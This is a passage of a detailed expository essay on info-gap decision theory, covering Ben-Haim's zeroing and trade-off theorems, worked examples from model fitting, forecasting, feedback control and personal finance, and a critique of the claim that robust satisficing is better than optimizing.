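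A military example in the same notes shows how the robustness of a ranking differs from that of a predicted margin. Ben-Haim uses an index of effectiveness to compare three ways of equipping an army. An innovative force scores about 140,400 and a conservative one about 102,900, so the predicted margin is about 37,500. But the index may omit a term that affects either force, and Ben-Haim lets this term be as large as h times the average of the two scores. In the worst case, it lowers the innovative force's score and raises the conservative force's, each by that amount. The guaranteed margin is the predicted margin minus h times the sum of the scores.

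If an analyst requires the innovative force to win by the full 37,500, the robustness is zero. If it only has to match the conservative force's score, the robustness is 37,500/243,300, or about 0.15, so the ranking survives errors of up to about 15% of the average score. Positive robustness can still be small. The innovative force also outscores a standard one, but errors of 7% could reverse that ranking.

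### How the literature states the result

Several statements of zeroing in the info-gap literature leave out the condition. Ben-Haim and Cogan write that trade-off and zeroing hold for all info-gap robustness functions. In *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, Ben-Haim (2016) calls trade-off and zeroing "universal characteristics" of robustness curves. Ben-Haim also writes in *How to Evaluate and Manage Risk When We Don’t Know Probabilities* that "maximal aspirations have zero robustness".

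Trade-off holds for every robustness function, but zeroing does not, as the fixed payment of 7 shows. If the contract were the nominal optimum, a decision maker could demand the highest predicted reward and still have a robustness of 1. The unconditional statements are correct for examples like the spring and the portfolio, where an arbitrarily small error can make the result worse.

A footnote in Ben-Haim's 2011 paper gives a condition for zeroing called "non-satiation", which means that the loss can always get worse as the uncertainty increases. This condition guarantees zeroing, but it is stricter than necessary if "always" covers every horizon. Suppose an insurer tops up A's reward to 6 whenever it falls below that. The guaranteed reward then stays at 6 from h = 1 upwards. A still has zero robustness at a demand of 10, because zeroing only requires that the reward can get worse for errors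 close to zero.

Sniedovich disputes the broader claim that options chosen to maximize reward have zero robustness. In *A Short Second Opinion on Info-Gap Decision Theory*, on the website The Spin Stops Here!, Sniedovich gives an example in which the option with the highest predicted reward has a robustness of 1.08. This example doesn't contradict the zeroing theorem, because the demand is 0, which is below the option's predicted reward. But Sniedovich is right that whether an option has zero robustness also depends on the demand.

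### What zero robustness does not mean

A can have zero robustness at a demand of 10 and still yield at least 10 with a probability of one half. This happens when u has a continuous probability distribution that is symmetric about the estimate, because u is then as likely to be above 0 as below it. The same is true of any reward that varies linearly with several unknowns, such as the return on a portfolio, because each error is as likely as its opposite and the two change the reward by equal amounts in opposite directions.

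With a different distribution or a different reward, the probability could be almost anything. For example, a cautious forecaster might choose an estimate that u has a 99% chance of exceeding. A would then have a 99% chance of achieving at least its predicted reward, but its robustness at that reward would still be zero.

In the 2016 paper, Ben-Haim analyses a case at the other extreme, a metal plate with a drilled hole. If the hole is perfectly circular, the greatest stress at its edge is twice the stress applied to the plate. Almost any irregularity in the outline raises this stress, so the stress at a real hole has practically no chance of matching the prediction.

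Robustness and probability can rank two options in opposite orders. At a demand of 10, the fixed-penalty contract is more robust than A. If u has a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the contract has a 95% probability of paying 10, compared with 50% for A. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, the robustness values are the same, but the contract's probability falls to 8% while A's stays at 50%.

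Ben-Haim gives conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, but they do not cover this comparison. The main theorem in the 2011 paper requires both options to have positive, finite robustness, which rules out A at a demand of 10. It also requires a reward that only rises or only falls as a single unknown increases, which rules out the contract.

Zero robustness also does not indicate how large a shortfall might be. Compare A with an option that yields 10 if u is 0 or more and nothing if u is negative. Both have zero robustness at a demand of 10. If u turns out to be −0.01, A yields 9.96 and the other option yields nothing. A decision maker can see this difference in advance only by looking at lower demands. At 9.9, A has a robustness of 0.025, whereas the other option has zero robustness at every demand above 0.

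## What do the theorems say about models fitted to data?

Fitting a model to data is also a choice between options. In Ben-Haim's lecture notes on estimation, the option q is a model, such as a line with a particular slope, and the mean squared error of its fit replaces the reward. Less error is better, so the demand r is the largest error the analyst will accept. The uncertain quantity u is a term missing from the model, such as a curve in a relationship that the model represents as a straight line. The estimate is that no term is missing, and U(h) allows for larger missing terms as h grows.

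Ben-Haim's theorem is that every model has zero robustness at the error it achieves on the data. This includes the least-squares model, which has the smallest mean squared error of the models considered.

The notes state the theorem without a condition, although zeroing in general needs one. For mean squared error, it is sufficient that U(h) contains the opposite of every missing term it contains. Suppose the model is off by e at some data point. If a missing term adds v to the prediction there, the squared error becomes (e + v)², and the opposite term makes it (e − v)². Their average is e² + v², which is more than e². The same is true after averaging over all the data points, so either the missing term or its opposite must make the fit worse. Because every U(h) with h > 0 contains such a pair, a model's own fit is not guaranteed at any positive horizon.

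### A line with a missing term

Suppose that measurements at i = 1, 2, 3 give y = 1, 2, 4, and that an analyst fits the line y = qi. The true relationship may also contain a term ui², with u between −h and h. Ben-Haim's notes analyse this kind of model in general. With the missing term included, the mean squared error is

ξ₂ + 2ξ₁u + ξ₀u²

where ξ₂ is the mean of (qi − yᵢ)², ξ₁ is the mean of i²(qi − yᵢ), and ξ₀ is the mean of i⁴. The error is largest when u is as far from zero as U(h) allows and has the same sign as ξ₁. The worst error at horizon h is therefore

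ξ₂ + 2|ξ₁|h + ξ₀h²

Setting this equal to r and taking the positive solution for h gives

ĥ(q,r) = (√(ξ₁² + ξ₀(r − ξ₂)) − |ξ₁|)/ξ₀

or zero if r is no higher than ξ₂, the error that the line achieves on the data.

For these data, ξ₀ = 98/3 and ξ₁ = 12q − 15. The least-squares slope is Σiyᵢ/Σi² = 17/14 ≈ 1.214, with an error of 0.119. A slope of 1.25 fits slightly worse, with an error of 0.125, but it makes ξ₁ zero.

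| Acceptable error | Robustness of q = 17/14 | Robustness of q = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.073 |

If an error of 0.2 is acceptable, the worse fit tolerates about 25% more structural error than the better fit. The better fit tolerates more when the acceptable error is below about 0.127.

The least-squares line passes 0.36 below the last data point. A negative u lowers the line most at that point, because i² is 9 there, and so widens the gap. With a slope of 1.25, that gap is only 0.25, and the effects of a small u at the three points cancel. If the acceptable error is above about 0.131, 1.25 is the most robust slope.

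The result depends on the shape of the missing term. If the term were ui instead of ui², omitting it would be equivalent to an error in the slope. Least squares chooses the slope so that small changes in it barely affect the mean squared error, so the least-squares line would be the most robust line at every acceptable error above 0.119. Ben-Haim therefore claims only that sub-optimal models can be more robust than the optimal one.

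A one-sided missing term can also create an exception to zeroing. If the analyst knows that u cannot be negative, a small missing term improves the fit of the least-squares line, so the line's robustness at its own error is 0.026 rather than zero.

The data in this example contain evidence about u. Fitting qi + ui² by least squares gives u = 0.24 and reduces the error to 0.018. An analyst who suspects that the term was present during the measurements should probably estimate it instead of guarding against it. The robustness calculation makes more sense if the relationship may change after the measurements, for example through wear. If the new observations differ from the old ones by wi², with w between −h and h, the same formula gives the line's worst error on the new observations, and the old data contain no evidence about w.

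Ben-Haim (2012), in *Modeling and Design of a Hertzian Contact*, gives an example of this kind, in which an engineer estimates the stiffness of two metal spheres pressed together. The spheres in service may be stiffer than the ones tested. In one simulated test, an estimate 1% above the nominal stiffness is more robust than the nominal estimate, although its squared error is higher (3.12 compared with 2.84). Part of this advantage arises because Ben-Haim sets the acceptable error at five times each estimate's own error, which gives the worse estimate a looser limit.

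*Info-Gap Modeling of Force-Displacement* (2025) uses a simpler model to contrast the least-squares stiffness with the stiffness whose fit remains adequate under the greatest uncertainty. Choosing the second stiffness is robust satisficing, with models as the options.

The measure of fit can also be likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to the data. In Ben-Haim's estimation notes, an analyst fits an exponential distribution to 20 simulated observations, but the shape of the distribution may be wrong. Every fitted rate has zero robustness at its own likelihood. Over 500 repetitions, a rate 10% above the best-fitting rate typically became more robust than the best-fitting rate once the analyst accepted about half the maximum likelihood. A rate 10% below it was always less robust.

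### The slope of a regression

Zeroing also applies to an estimated coefficient. The least-squares slope of a regression with an intercept is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. Ben-Haim supposes that each of these may be wrong by a fraction h of its estimate. The slope errs most when the covariance is too small by that fraction and the variance too large, in which case the true slope is (1 + h)/(1 − h) times the estimate. The error, as a fraction of the estimated slope, is 2h/(1 − h). If the analyst will accept a fractional error of ρ, the robustness is

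ĥ = ρ/(2 + ρ)

For example, if the slope has to be within 20% of its estimate, the covariance and the variance can each be wrong by up to about 9%. If the slope has to equal its estimate exactly, the robustness is zero.

Ben-Haim's motivating example is the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. In US data, inflation was about 0.87 percentage points lower for each additional point of unemployment in 1961–1967, and 3.34 points lower in 1980–1983. An economist who used the first slope for the second period would have been wrong by 284% of the estimate. By the formula, an error of that size requires a robustness of 0.59.

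Here too, a different slope can be more robust than the least-squares one. Errors in the covariance and variance can increase the size of the slope more than they can reduce it. At h = 0.2, for instance, the true slope may be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5 times the estimate. A slope 5% steeper than the estimate is nearer the middle of that range and is more robust when the acceptable error is above 25%.

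### Forecasting when the system may change

*Info-Gap Forecasting and the Advantage of Sub-Optimal Models* (Ben-Haim, 2009) applies the same idea to a system that has been stable but may be about to change. In the simplest case, each value is the previous value multiplied by a growth coefficient. The forecaster has estimated the coefficient from past data but can forecast with a different one.

The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which some other coefficient is more robust than the fitted one. The main condition is that the uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose at horizon h the true value may be up to c above the fitted forecast and up to a below it. The fitted forecast's worst error is the larger of a and c. A forecast in the middle of the range has a worst error of (a + c)/2, which is smaller unless a and c are equal. If they are equal, the fitted forecast is already in the middle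 and no other forecast is more robust. Ben-Haim omits this condition when summarizing the theorem and says that a more robust sub-optimal model exists for any positive forecast error.

In the paper's numerical example, the last value is 1 and the fitted coefficient is 1.05, but growth may drift upwards. If the forecast for the next period may err by 5% of its nominal value, the fitted coefficient has a robustness of 0.05. Ben-Haim reports a robustness of 0.19 for a coefficient of 1.2, but the paper's formula gives zero, because a forecast of 1.2 is already 14% too high if growth stays at 1.05. Raising the coefficient by less does help, and a coefficient of 1.10 has a robustness of 0.098. The paper's comparison for a forecast two periods ahead is correct, but it allows an error of 50%. The robustness is then 0.34 for a coefficient of 1.2 and 0.22 for the fitted one.

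The same slip affects the paper's main practical example, a forecast of the European Central Bank's interest rate on overnight loans. The rate was 5.25% on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks in the United States, and a cut seemed likely. Ben-Haim chooses a forecast of 4.83% and says that it is guaranteed to err by no more than 2% of the current rate for any cut of up to 10%. There was no such guarantee, because the forecast would have been wrong by 8% if the bank had left the rate alone. The forecast was still good, as the bank announced a rate of 4.75% on 18 September.

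To cover everything from no change to a 10% cut, the forecaster has to forecast the midpoint, 4.99%, and accept an error of up to 5% of the old rate. That forecast would have missed the announced rate by 4.5% of the old rate, compared with 9.5% for a forecast of no change. So the adjustment roughly halves the error, but it can't achieve the precision Ben-Haim describes.

A second theorem concerns the probability that a forecast is accurate enough. Moving the forecast upwards brings some higher outcomes within the permitted error and leaves out some lower ones. This raises the probability of success if the outcomes it adds are more likely than the ones it loses. Ben-Haim calls the uncertainty model coherent with the true probabilities if it is lopsided in the direction in which moving the forecast raises the probability of success. The theorem shows that a more robust forecast is then also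 more likely to succeed, but that it is less likely to succeed if the analyst has the direction wrong. The advantage over the fitted model therefore depends on knowing something that isn't in the data, such as central banks' tendency to cut rates after a shock.

### Looseness of prediction

François Hemez, an engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, worked with Ben-Haim on whether engineers can trust a simulation in untested conditions. *Info-Gap Robustness for the Correlation of Tests and Simulations* (Hemez and Ben-Haim, 2004) studies a carriage that falls onto a concrete floor, sending a shock through a layer of foam into a steel cylinder. With every input at its nominal value, the simulation differs from the measurements by 14.5%. The experimenters did not measure one of the inputs, how tightly the bolts hold the assembly together. If a difference of 20% is acceptable, this input can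 be wrong by up to 24% of the distance from its nominal value to either end of its plausible range.

Several quite different combinations of inputs reproduced the measurements about equally well. Such combinations may give different predictions for a new situation. In *The Myth of Science-based Predictive Modeling*, Hemez (2004) uses the term looseness for the difference between the highest and lowest predictions over all the models in U(ĥ), where ĥ is the robustness at the acceptable error.

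In the example of the line fitted to three points, suppose the analyst accepts an error of 0.2 and wants a prediction for i = 4. At horizon h, a missing term ui² can change that prediction by up to 16h, whichever line is used. The least-squares line predicts 4.86 ± 0.61, and the more robust line, with a slope of 1.25, predicts 5 ± 0.77. The more robust line has a wider range only because it meets the acceptable error up to a larger horizon, so the wider range does not make it the worse predictor.

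Hemez presents two theorems. The first is the trade-off theorem, with fitting error in place of reward. The second is that, of two models at the same limit, the more robust one is at least as loose. It requires nesting and an axiom of translation, under which the sets U(h) around the two models differ only in their centres.

Ben-Haim's notes give a version of the second theorem based on Hemez and Ben-Haim (2012), *Robustness, fidelity and prediction-looseness of models*. In this version, looseness is the whole set of possible complete models. The result follows almost immediately because the more robust model has the larger horizon, so by nesting and translation its set contains a shifted copy of the other model's set.

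Hemez's version, about the range of predictions, holds if the models' predictions respond to errors in the same way, as those of the two lines do, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that two models match a test exactly and that an error of 1 is acceptable. For each unit of error in a parameter, Model 1's prediction for the test changes by 0.1 and Model 2's by 1, so Model 1's robustness is 10 and Model 2's is 1. In an untested situation, Model 1's prediction might not depend on the parameter, while Model 2's still changes by 1 per unit. Model 1 is then more robust, yet its looseness is zero, compared with 2 for Model 2.

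No such assumption is needed for a single model, because accepting a larger fitting error cannot shrink U(ĥ) or narrow the range of predictions within it.

Hemez illustrates the theory with a crushable foam whose stress-strain curve varied considerably among four samples. U(h) contains the curves within a distance h of the nominal one. For a low drop onto a thin pad, the worst error in the predicted peak acceleration rises from 2.3% at h = 0.1 to 2.7% at h = 0.8, then jumps to 6.6% at h = 0.9. If an error of 3% is acceptable, the robustness is about 0.8.

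Zero robustness implies only that small errors in the best-fitting model can make its fit worse. Hemez goes further and concludes that they can lead to large prediction errors. In the foam example, the worst error grows by less than half a percentage point between h = 0.1 and h = 0.8. Hemez concedes in a footnote that a model can be both accurate and very robust, and that the theorem only rules out improving its fit further without losing robustness.

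### Overfitting and regularization

Statisticians have long known that the model with the best fit to a sample may predict badly. A model with many adjustable parameters can overfit, reproducing random noise in the sample as well as the real pattern. Regularization, a common remedy, adds a penalty to the fitting error, often for large coefficients, so that the model follows the sample less closely.

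A larger sample reduces both overfitting and the related problem of selecting whichever model had the luckiest sample, because the noise averages out. It doesn't reduce structural error. If the values 1, 2 and 4 were each averages of a million measurements, they would contain almost no noise, but every robustness value in the example would be unchanged.

The two problems can require opposite adjustments. A penalty on large coefficients lowers the slope below the least-squares value of 1.214, whereas protecting against a missing ui² term requires raising it to 1.25. At an acceptable error of 0.2, a slope of 1.2 has a robustness of 0.034, compared with 0.038 for the least-squares line.

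The remedies coincide for some other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that the positions i = 1, 2, 3 are themselves uncertain, and that U(h) contains every set of errors in them whose squares add up to at most h². Let E(q) be the square root of the sum of the squared fitting errors. An error in a position changes the prediction there by q times as much, and in the worst case all these changes add to the existing errors in proportion. The worst value of E at horizon h is then

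E(q) + h|q|

This is the fitting error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficient, the quantity that regularization minimizes. Setting it to an acceptable value of 1 gives a robustness of (1 − E(q))/|q|. The least-squares line has a robustness of 0.331, and a line with a slope of 1.2 has a robustness of 0.333. Here a little shrinkage increases robustness, and the size of the penalty depends on how large a position error the analyst wants to allow for.

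Ben-Haim's notes also examine a form of Tychonov regularization that penalizes the distance between a model's response and a prior estimate of the response. The model predicts how a structure responds to a force, and the missing term can be any vector of length up to h added to the response. At a fixed penalty weight, the model with the lowest penalized error is more robust than any model with a higher one. Fit and robustness do not conflict here because the model can already produce any response vector, so the fitting procedure takes the form of the missing term into account. When the weight is zero, ordinary least squares is therefore the most robust choice.

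Ben-Haim also proves that increasing the weight lowers the robustness of the best model at a given acceptable error. The acceptable error in this theorem includes the penalty, so a heavier weight makes the same numerical limit stricter. The trade-off theorem already rules out any gain in robustness from a stricter limit, so this result is not in itself an argument against regularization.

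## Do the theorems show that maximizing is a mistake?

Ben-Haim concludes from the two theorems that when a model may be badly wrong, people should often not choose the option it ranks first. The argument has five steps.

1. People choose between options using models that may be wrong by an unknown amount.
2. By the zeroing theorem, even a tiny error can make an option fall short of its predicted reward. This is as true of the nominal optimum as of any other option.
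3. Predicted rewards are therefore a poor basis for choice.
4. By the trade-off theorem, an option can tolerate larger errors if the decision maker demands less of it.
5. The decision maker should therefore set an adequate demand and choose the option with the greatest robustness at that demand.

Ben-Haim's 2011 paper summarizes this in the claim that "satisficing is more robust than optimizing". His *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* grants that using one's models to get the best outcome is attractive, and perhaps even a moral imperative. But under severe uncertainty the models may be badly wrong, including any probabilities they contain.

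*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) applies the argument to a student choosing between six colleges. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, such as location and field biology, weight the scores by importance and pick the highest total. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, since a seventeen-year-old's interests may change. Some influences, such as the student's roommate, can't be scored at all. The paper recommends choosing the college that would remain satisfactory under the largest errors in these guesses. Simon had recommended satisficing because people can't process enough information, whereas Schwartz and colleagues argue that the information doesn't exist, so even an ideal reasoner should satisfice.

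In their example, Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one. If the student needs at least one, Brown can lose two and still be satisfactory, while Swarthmore can't lose any. That is a good reason to choose Brown, but it comes from Brown's staffing and not from the zeroing theorem.

### Every option has the same zero

A and B each have zero robustness at their own predicted reward, which is 10 for A and 8 for B. If this counted against choosing A, it would count equally against choosing B. The theorem applies to every option that meets its condition, so it can't be a reason to choose one of them over another.

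To compare A and B, we need to hold them to the same demand. At any demand from 8 up to (but not including) 10, A is the only option with any robustness. More generally, when the demand lies between the highest predicted reward and the next highest, every option except the nominal optimum falls short even if the model is exactly right. So at the demands closest to the optimum's prediction, where its robustness is smallest, no other option has any robustness.

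The claim that satisficing is more robust than optimizing compares two demands on the same option. Choosing A and demanding only 7 gives a robustness of 0.75, while demanding 10 from A gives zero. Lowering the demand is enough to gain this robustness, so switching from A to B needs a separate justification.

Ben-Haim describes optimizing as the special case of satisficing in which the adequate outcome is the predicted optimum. This is nearly right, except that at a demand of exactly 10, A and B tie because both have zero robustness. Just below 10, only A has any robustness, so a robust satisficer chooses A, as a maximizer would.

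### Where the curves cross

The guaranteed rewards of A (10 − 4h) and B (8 − h) are equal at h = 2/3, where both are 22/3, or about 7.33. B is more robust at demands below 22/3, and A is more robust at demands between 22/3 and 10.

More generally, let two options have predicted rewards p₁ > p₂ and sensitivities s₁ > s₂, with guaranteed rewards that fall in straight lines. Their robustness curves cross at the horizon

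h× = (p₁ − p₂)/(s₁ − s₂)

and at the demand r× = p₂ − s₂h×. The case against the nominal optimum therefore needs two premises that neither theorem supplies. Some other option must be less sensitive to error, and the demand must be below r×.

How low the demand has to be depends heavily on the rival's sensitivity. The table varies only B's sensitivity, with the predicted rewards of A and B and A's sensitivity of 4 held fixed.

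| Sensitivity of B | B is more robust at demands below |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 or more | never |

The gap between the predictions also matters. If A's predicted reward were 8.1 instead of 10, B (with its original sensitivity of 1) would be more robust at every demand below 7.97. Schwartz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which several excellent colleges are so close that nobody can tell which is best, but some would hold up better than others if things went wrong. The student gives up almost no predicted quality by choosing the most robust one.

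Ben-Haim's technical work includes these premises. The 2011 paper says that the nominal optimum and the robust choice may differ if their curves cross, depending on the demand. *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) gives the exact conditions for straight-line curves and demands of zero or more. An optimizer and a robust satisficer choose differently only if one option has the higher predicted reward, the other has the higher ratio of predicted reward to sensitivity, and the demand is below the point where the curves cross. The ratio is an option's robustness at a demand of zero, which is 2.5 for A and 8 for B.

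One example in the notes is an animal that must decide whether to keep feeding in its current patch or move to another. Suppose it expects to gain 10 units of energy by staying. The other patch should yield 13, but getting there uses 4, so the predicted gain from moving is 9. If each patch's yield may be wrong by a fraction h, the robustness of staying at a demand of r is 1 − r/10, and that of moving is 1 − (r + 4)/13. At a demand of 5, these are 0.5 and 0.31. Staying is more robust at every positive demand below 10, so the optimizer and the robust satisficer both stay.

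Now suppose the other patch has an expected yield of 16, so the predicted gain from moving is 12. An error of 10% reduces the gain by 1.6 units after moving but only 1 unit after staying. The curves cross at a demand of about 6.7. An animal that needs 5 units to survive the night should stay, and one that needs 8 should move.

According to the notes, a preliminary survey of 34 studies suggests that many kinds of animal robustly satisfice. Only choices like the second one can provide evidence of this, because both strategies lead to the same behaviour when staying has the higher predicted gain.

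### How the analyst sets the sensitivities

In some problems, the result depends on how unreliable the analyst assumes each estimate to be. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments are an example. In the version Ben-Haim uses, one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $1,000 by drawing a black ball mostly choose the known urn. This suggests they expect more than 49 white balls in the unknown urn. Yet when white wins instead, most of them choose the known urn again, contrary to expected-utility theory's prediction.

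Ben-Haim's explanation is that people want a reliable chance of winning and trust their estimate for the unknown urn less. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of white from the unknown urn but considers this estimate five times as uncertain as the 49% for the known one. At horizon h, the guaranteed chances are 0.49(1 − h) for the known urn and 0.5(1 − 5h) for the unknown urn. The known urn is then more robust at any demanded chance below about 48.8%. This reversal depends on the factor of five, which the analyst chooses, since someone who considered the two estimates equally uncertain would always find the unknown urn more robust.

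The same notes contain a case in which no reversal is possible. A person choosing between two lotteries knows the probabilities but is unsure how much each prize would be worth to them. Ben-Haim demands that the chosen lottery's expected utility exceed the other's by at least a given margin. An error that lowers this margin for one lottery raises it by the same amount for the other, so both choices are equally sensitive to error. The lottery with the higher predicted utility is therefore more robust at every demand where the two differ in robustness.

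### Hitting a target

The nominal optimum can also be the least sensitive option. Suppose we have to choose a number q as close as possible to an unknown number u, as when pointing an antenna at a satellite whose position we have only estimated. The reward is

R(q,u) = −(q − u)²

The reward has a maximum of 0 and falls with the square of the miss. U(h) is the interval from ũ − h to ũ + h. The nominal optimum is to aim at the estimate, q = ũ.

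If we aim at a distance d from the estimate, the largest possible miss at horizon h is d + h, because the target may be off in the opposite direction. The guaranteed reward is −(d + h)². Setting this equal to r and solving for h gives

ĥ(q,r) = √(−r) − d

or zero if this is negative. For example, a demand of −9 means that we must hit within 3 of the target. Aiming at the estimate has a robustness of 3, and aiming 1 away from it has a robustness of 2.

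Both theorems hold for the nominal optimum. Its robustness is √(−r), which falls as the demand rises and reaches zero at the predicted reward of 0. Yet it is the most robust option at every demand below 0, because any other choice already misses by d, which leaves that much less room for error. At a demand of 0, every option has zero robustness. So a decision maker could accept both theorems, adopt robust satisficing, and still aim exactly where a maximizer would.

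This result depends on symmetry. Suppose the target could be up to 2h above the estimate but only h below it. The worst miss from aiming at the estimate would then be 2h, so with a permitted miss of 3, aiming there would have a robustness of 1.5. Aiming 1 above the estimate would have a robustness of 2, since at h = 2 the target would be at most 3 away in either direction. Aiming to one side would also be better if misses in one direction were worse than misses in the other. We would have to establish such an asymmetry, in the errors or in their consequences, before deciding against the optimum.

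### Feedback controllers

Engineers have studied the robustness of optimal designs in control theory, with mixed results. A feedback controller measures how far a system has moved from its target and pushes it back. A linear-quadratic regulator is the optimal controller for a linear model, in the sense that it minimizes the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time.

The engineer here usually needs the system to be stable, so that deviations die away instead of growing, which is a much weaker demand than achieving the predicted minimum cost. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit Rudolf Kalman with showing that linear-quadratic regulators have large stability margins. The system stays stable if the control action is up to 50% weaker than modelled, or stronger by any amount. It also tolerates a feedback lag of up to 60 degrees, a sixth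 of a cycle.

A small example shows how this fits with zeroing. Let x be a deviation that grows at a rate equal to its own size if nothing is done. The controller commands a correction of kx, and the machinery delivers m times that, where the estimate of m is 1. The deviation then changes at the rate (1 − km)x. If the cost is the total of 3x² + (kx)² over time, a starting deviation of 1 leads to a cost of

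(3 + k²)/(2(km − 1))

provided that km is greater than 1. Otherwise the deviation never dies away and the cost is infinite. With m = 1, the best choice is k = 3, which has a predicted cost of 3. A stronger controller with k = 4 has a predicted cost of 3.17. For both, the worst case at horizon h is that the machinery is too weak, with m = 1 − h.

| Highest acceptable cost | Robustness of k = 3 (optimal) | Robustness of k = 4 |
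| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| any finite cost | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The optimal controller has zero robustness at its predicted cost, but the machinery can lose up to two-thirds of its strength before the system becomes unstable. The stronger controller is more robust when the acceptable cost is above 4.5. An engineer who cared only about stability would therefore have a reason to choose the stronger controller, even though the optimal one is not fragile.

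Kalman's guarantee assumes that the controller can measure every variable that describes the state of the system, but controllers often have to estimate some of these variables from noisy measurements. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller combines the regulator with the best estimator, and it too is optimal for its model. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, concluded that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

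Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. The amount of modelling error the system can tolerate depends on how heavily the designer penalizes deviations and how strong the disturbances are. With both set to 1, the system becomes unstable if the control action is about 6% stronger than modelled. With both set to 10,000, an error of about 0.01% is enough. Each of these controllers has some margin, but no margin, however small, holds for all LQG controllers.

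The regulator and the LQG controller are both nominally optimal, but only the regulator has a guaranteed margin, which is generous. An engineer therefore can't infer much from a design's optimality about how much error it tolerates at a demand that matters. The engineer has to calculate the margin for each design, as Doyle recommended. Doyle also suggested that a less than optimal estimator might improve the margins. Ben-Haim favours this kind of exchange, and the reason for making it here is that the margin is small when the demand is stability.

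### What a maximizer has to demand

Someone who maximizes expected reward can accept both theorems and still choose A, because the choice requires only that A be better on average than B, not that A yield 10. If u has a mean of 0, A's expected reward is 10 and B's is 8, however widely u varies. The maximizer should worry about bias in the estimate. If the mean of u is really −1, A's expected reward is 6 and B's is 7.

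Choosing B can also maximize expected utility when the estimate is unbiased. Expected utility is the average of whatever a person values, and a person may value reaching a threshold. Suppose u is equally likely to take any value from −2 to 2. A then has a 68.75% chance of yielding at least 7, and B has a 75% chance, so B maximizes expected utility for someone who cares only about reaching 7.

B is harder to justify for someone who also values reward itself. Choosing B adds 6.25 percentage points to the chance of reaching 7 but gives up 2 units of expected reward. This is worthwhile only if falling short of 7 is at least as bad as losing 32 units of reward (2/0.0625), on top of the reward actually lost. That could be true if falling short meant bankruptcy or starvation. If 6.9 is nearly as good as 7, the maximizer should choose A.

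Schwartz and colleagues reply that this calculation requires probabilities, which people facing severe uncertainty don't have. A patient who has never lived with the side effects of prostate surgery may have no idea how wrong their expectations of them are, let alone how probable each possible error is. Inventing probabilities because decision theory requires them can mislead people. This is a serious objection to expected-utility calculations, but it does not rely on the zeroing theorem, since it would apply equally if every option had positive robustness at its prediction.

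They also consider a critic who adds robustness, or a penalty for variance, to the utility function and then maximizes the result. They reply that the new utility function also relies on best estimates, which may be wrong, so the decision maker should set an adequate level of the new utility and maximize robustness to errors in it. To avoid repeating this forever, they stop after one robustness analysis because, they argue, people have to make some judgement about what they do and don't know. But a maximizer could equally justify stopping after choosing a utility function that takes risk into account. Robustness also depends on judgements that may be wrong, such as how much more uncertain one urn is than another.

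### Demands and needs

Robust satisficing needs a way to set the demand, and Ben-Haim says that demands come from needs. A regulator may require the probability of failure to be below one in a million per year. The owner of a firm may at first want it to last as long as possible, but on reflection be content with confidence that it will last another 40 years. Stockbrokers advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of outperforming other brokers, which means meeting a threshold.

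Either option can be more robust, depending on what a person needs. Schwartz and colleagues propose that people saving for retirement should ask which investments would give them the million dollars they want under the widest range of conditions. Suppose two savers will retire in 20 years, one with $500,000 now and the other with $400,000. To reach a million, the first needs an average return of about 3.5% a year and the second about 4.7%. A share fund has a predicted return of 7% and a sensitivity of 3 percentage points per unit of h, while a bond fund has a predicted return of 5% and a sensitivity of 1.

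| Savings | Return needed | Robustness of shares | Robustness of bonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 3.5% | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| $400,000 | 4.7% | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The richer saver should choose bonds. Bonds leave too little margin above what the poorer saver needs, so the poorer saver should choose shares, which are the nominal optimum. Similarly, if the brokers need an exceptional return to beat the competition, their robust choice may be a very risky portfolio.

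For people who care only about meeting a need, Ben-Haim has a good argument that doesn't require probabilities. Suppose someone knows exactly what will happen if they keep their current technology, while a new technology looks better but is uncertain. If the current technology meets their need, keeping it is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching can't be worse. They can therefore identify the choice with the better chance of success without knowing the new technology's chance.

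The lecture notes extend this to cases in which both options are uncertain. If an option's reward minus its prediction, divided by its sensitivity, has the same probability distribution for both options, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the demand. For example, if the rewards of A and B are normally distributed around their predictions with standard deviations of 4 and 1, A has a 77% chance of meeting a demand of 7 and B has an 84% chance. At a demand of 9, the chances are 60% and 16%. The decision maker doesn't need to know that the distributions are normal. But the result can fail if one prediction is more biased than the other, or if the sensitivities are in the wrong proportion.

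Many goals have no natural threshold. For a charity that wants to save as many lives as possible, every additional life matters. If its options were A and B, with rewards in thousands of lives, it would choose B at a demand of 7.3 and A at a demand of 7.4. A need of "about seven thousand" is too imprecise to determine which demand to use. The robustness curves still show how much error each option can tolerate, but choosing a point on them requires a further judgement about the value of reward.

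Ben-Haim (2025) opens a talk abstract in *Info-Gap Theory* by saying that the search for ever better outcomes should guide decision makers. He then describes the dilemma of choosing between a promising but unfamiliar policy and a familiar one, and says that its resolution is "never unambiguous".

### Robust satisficing as a norm

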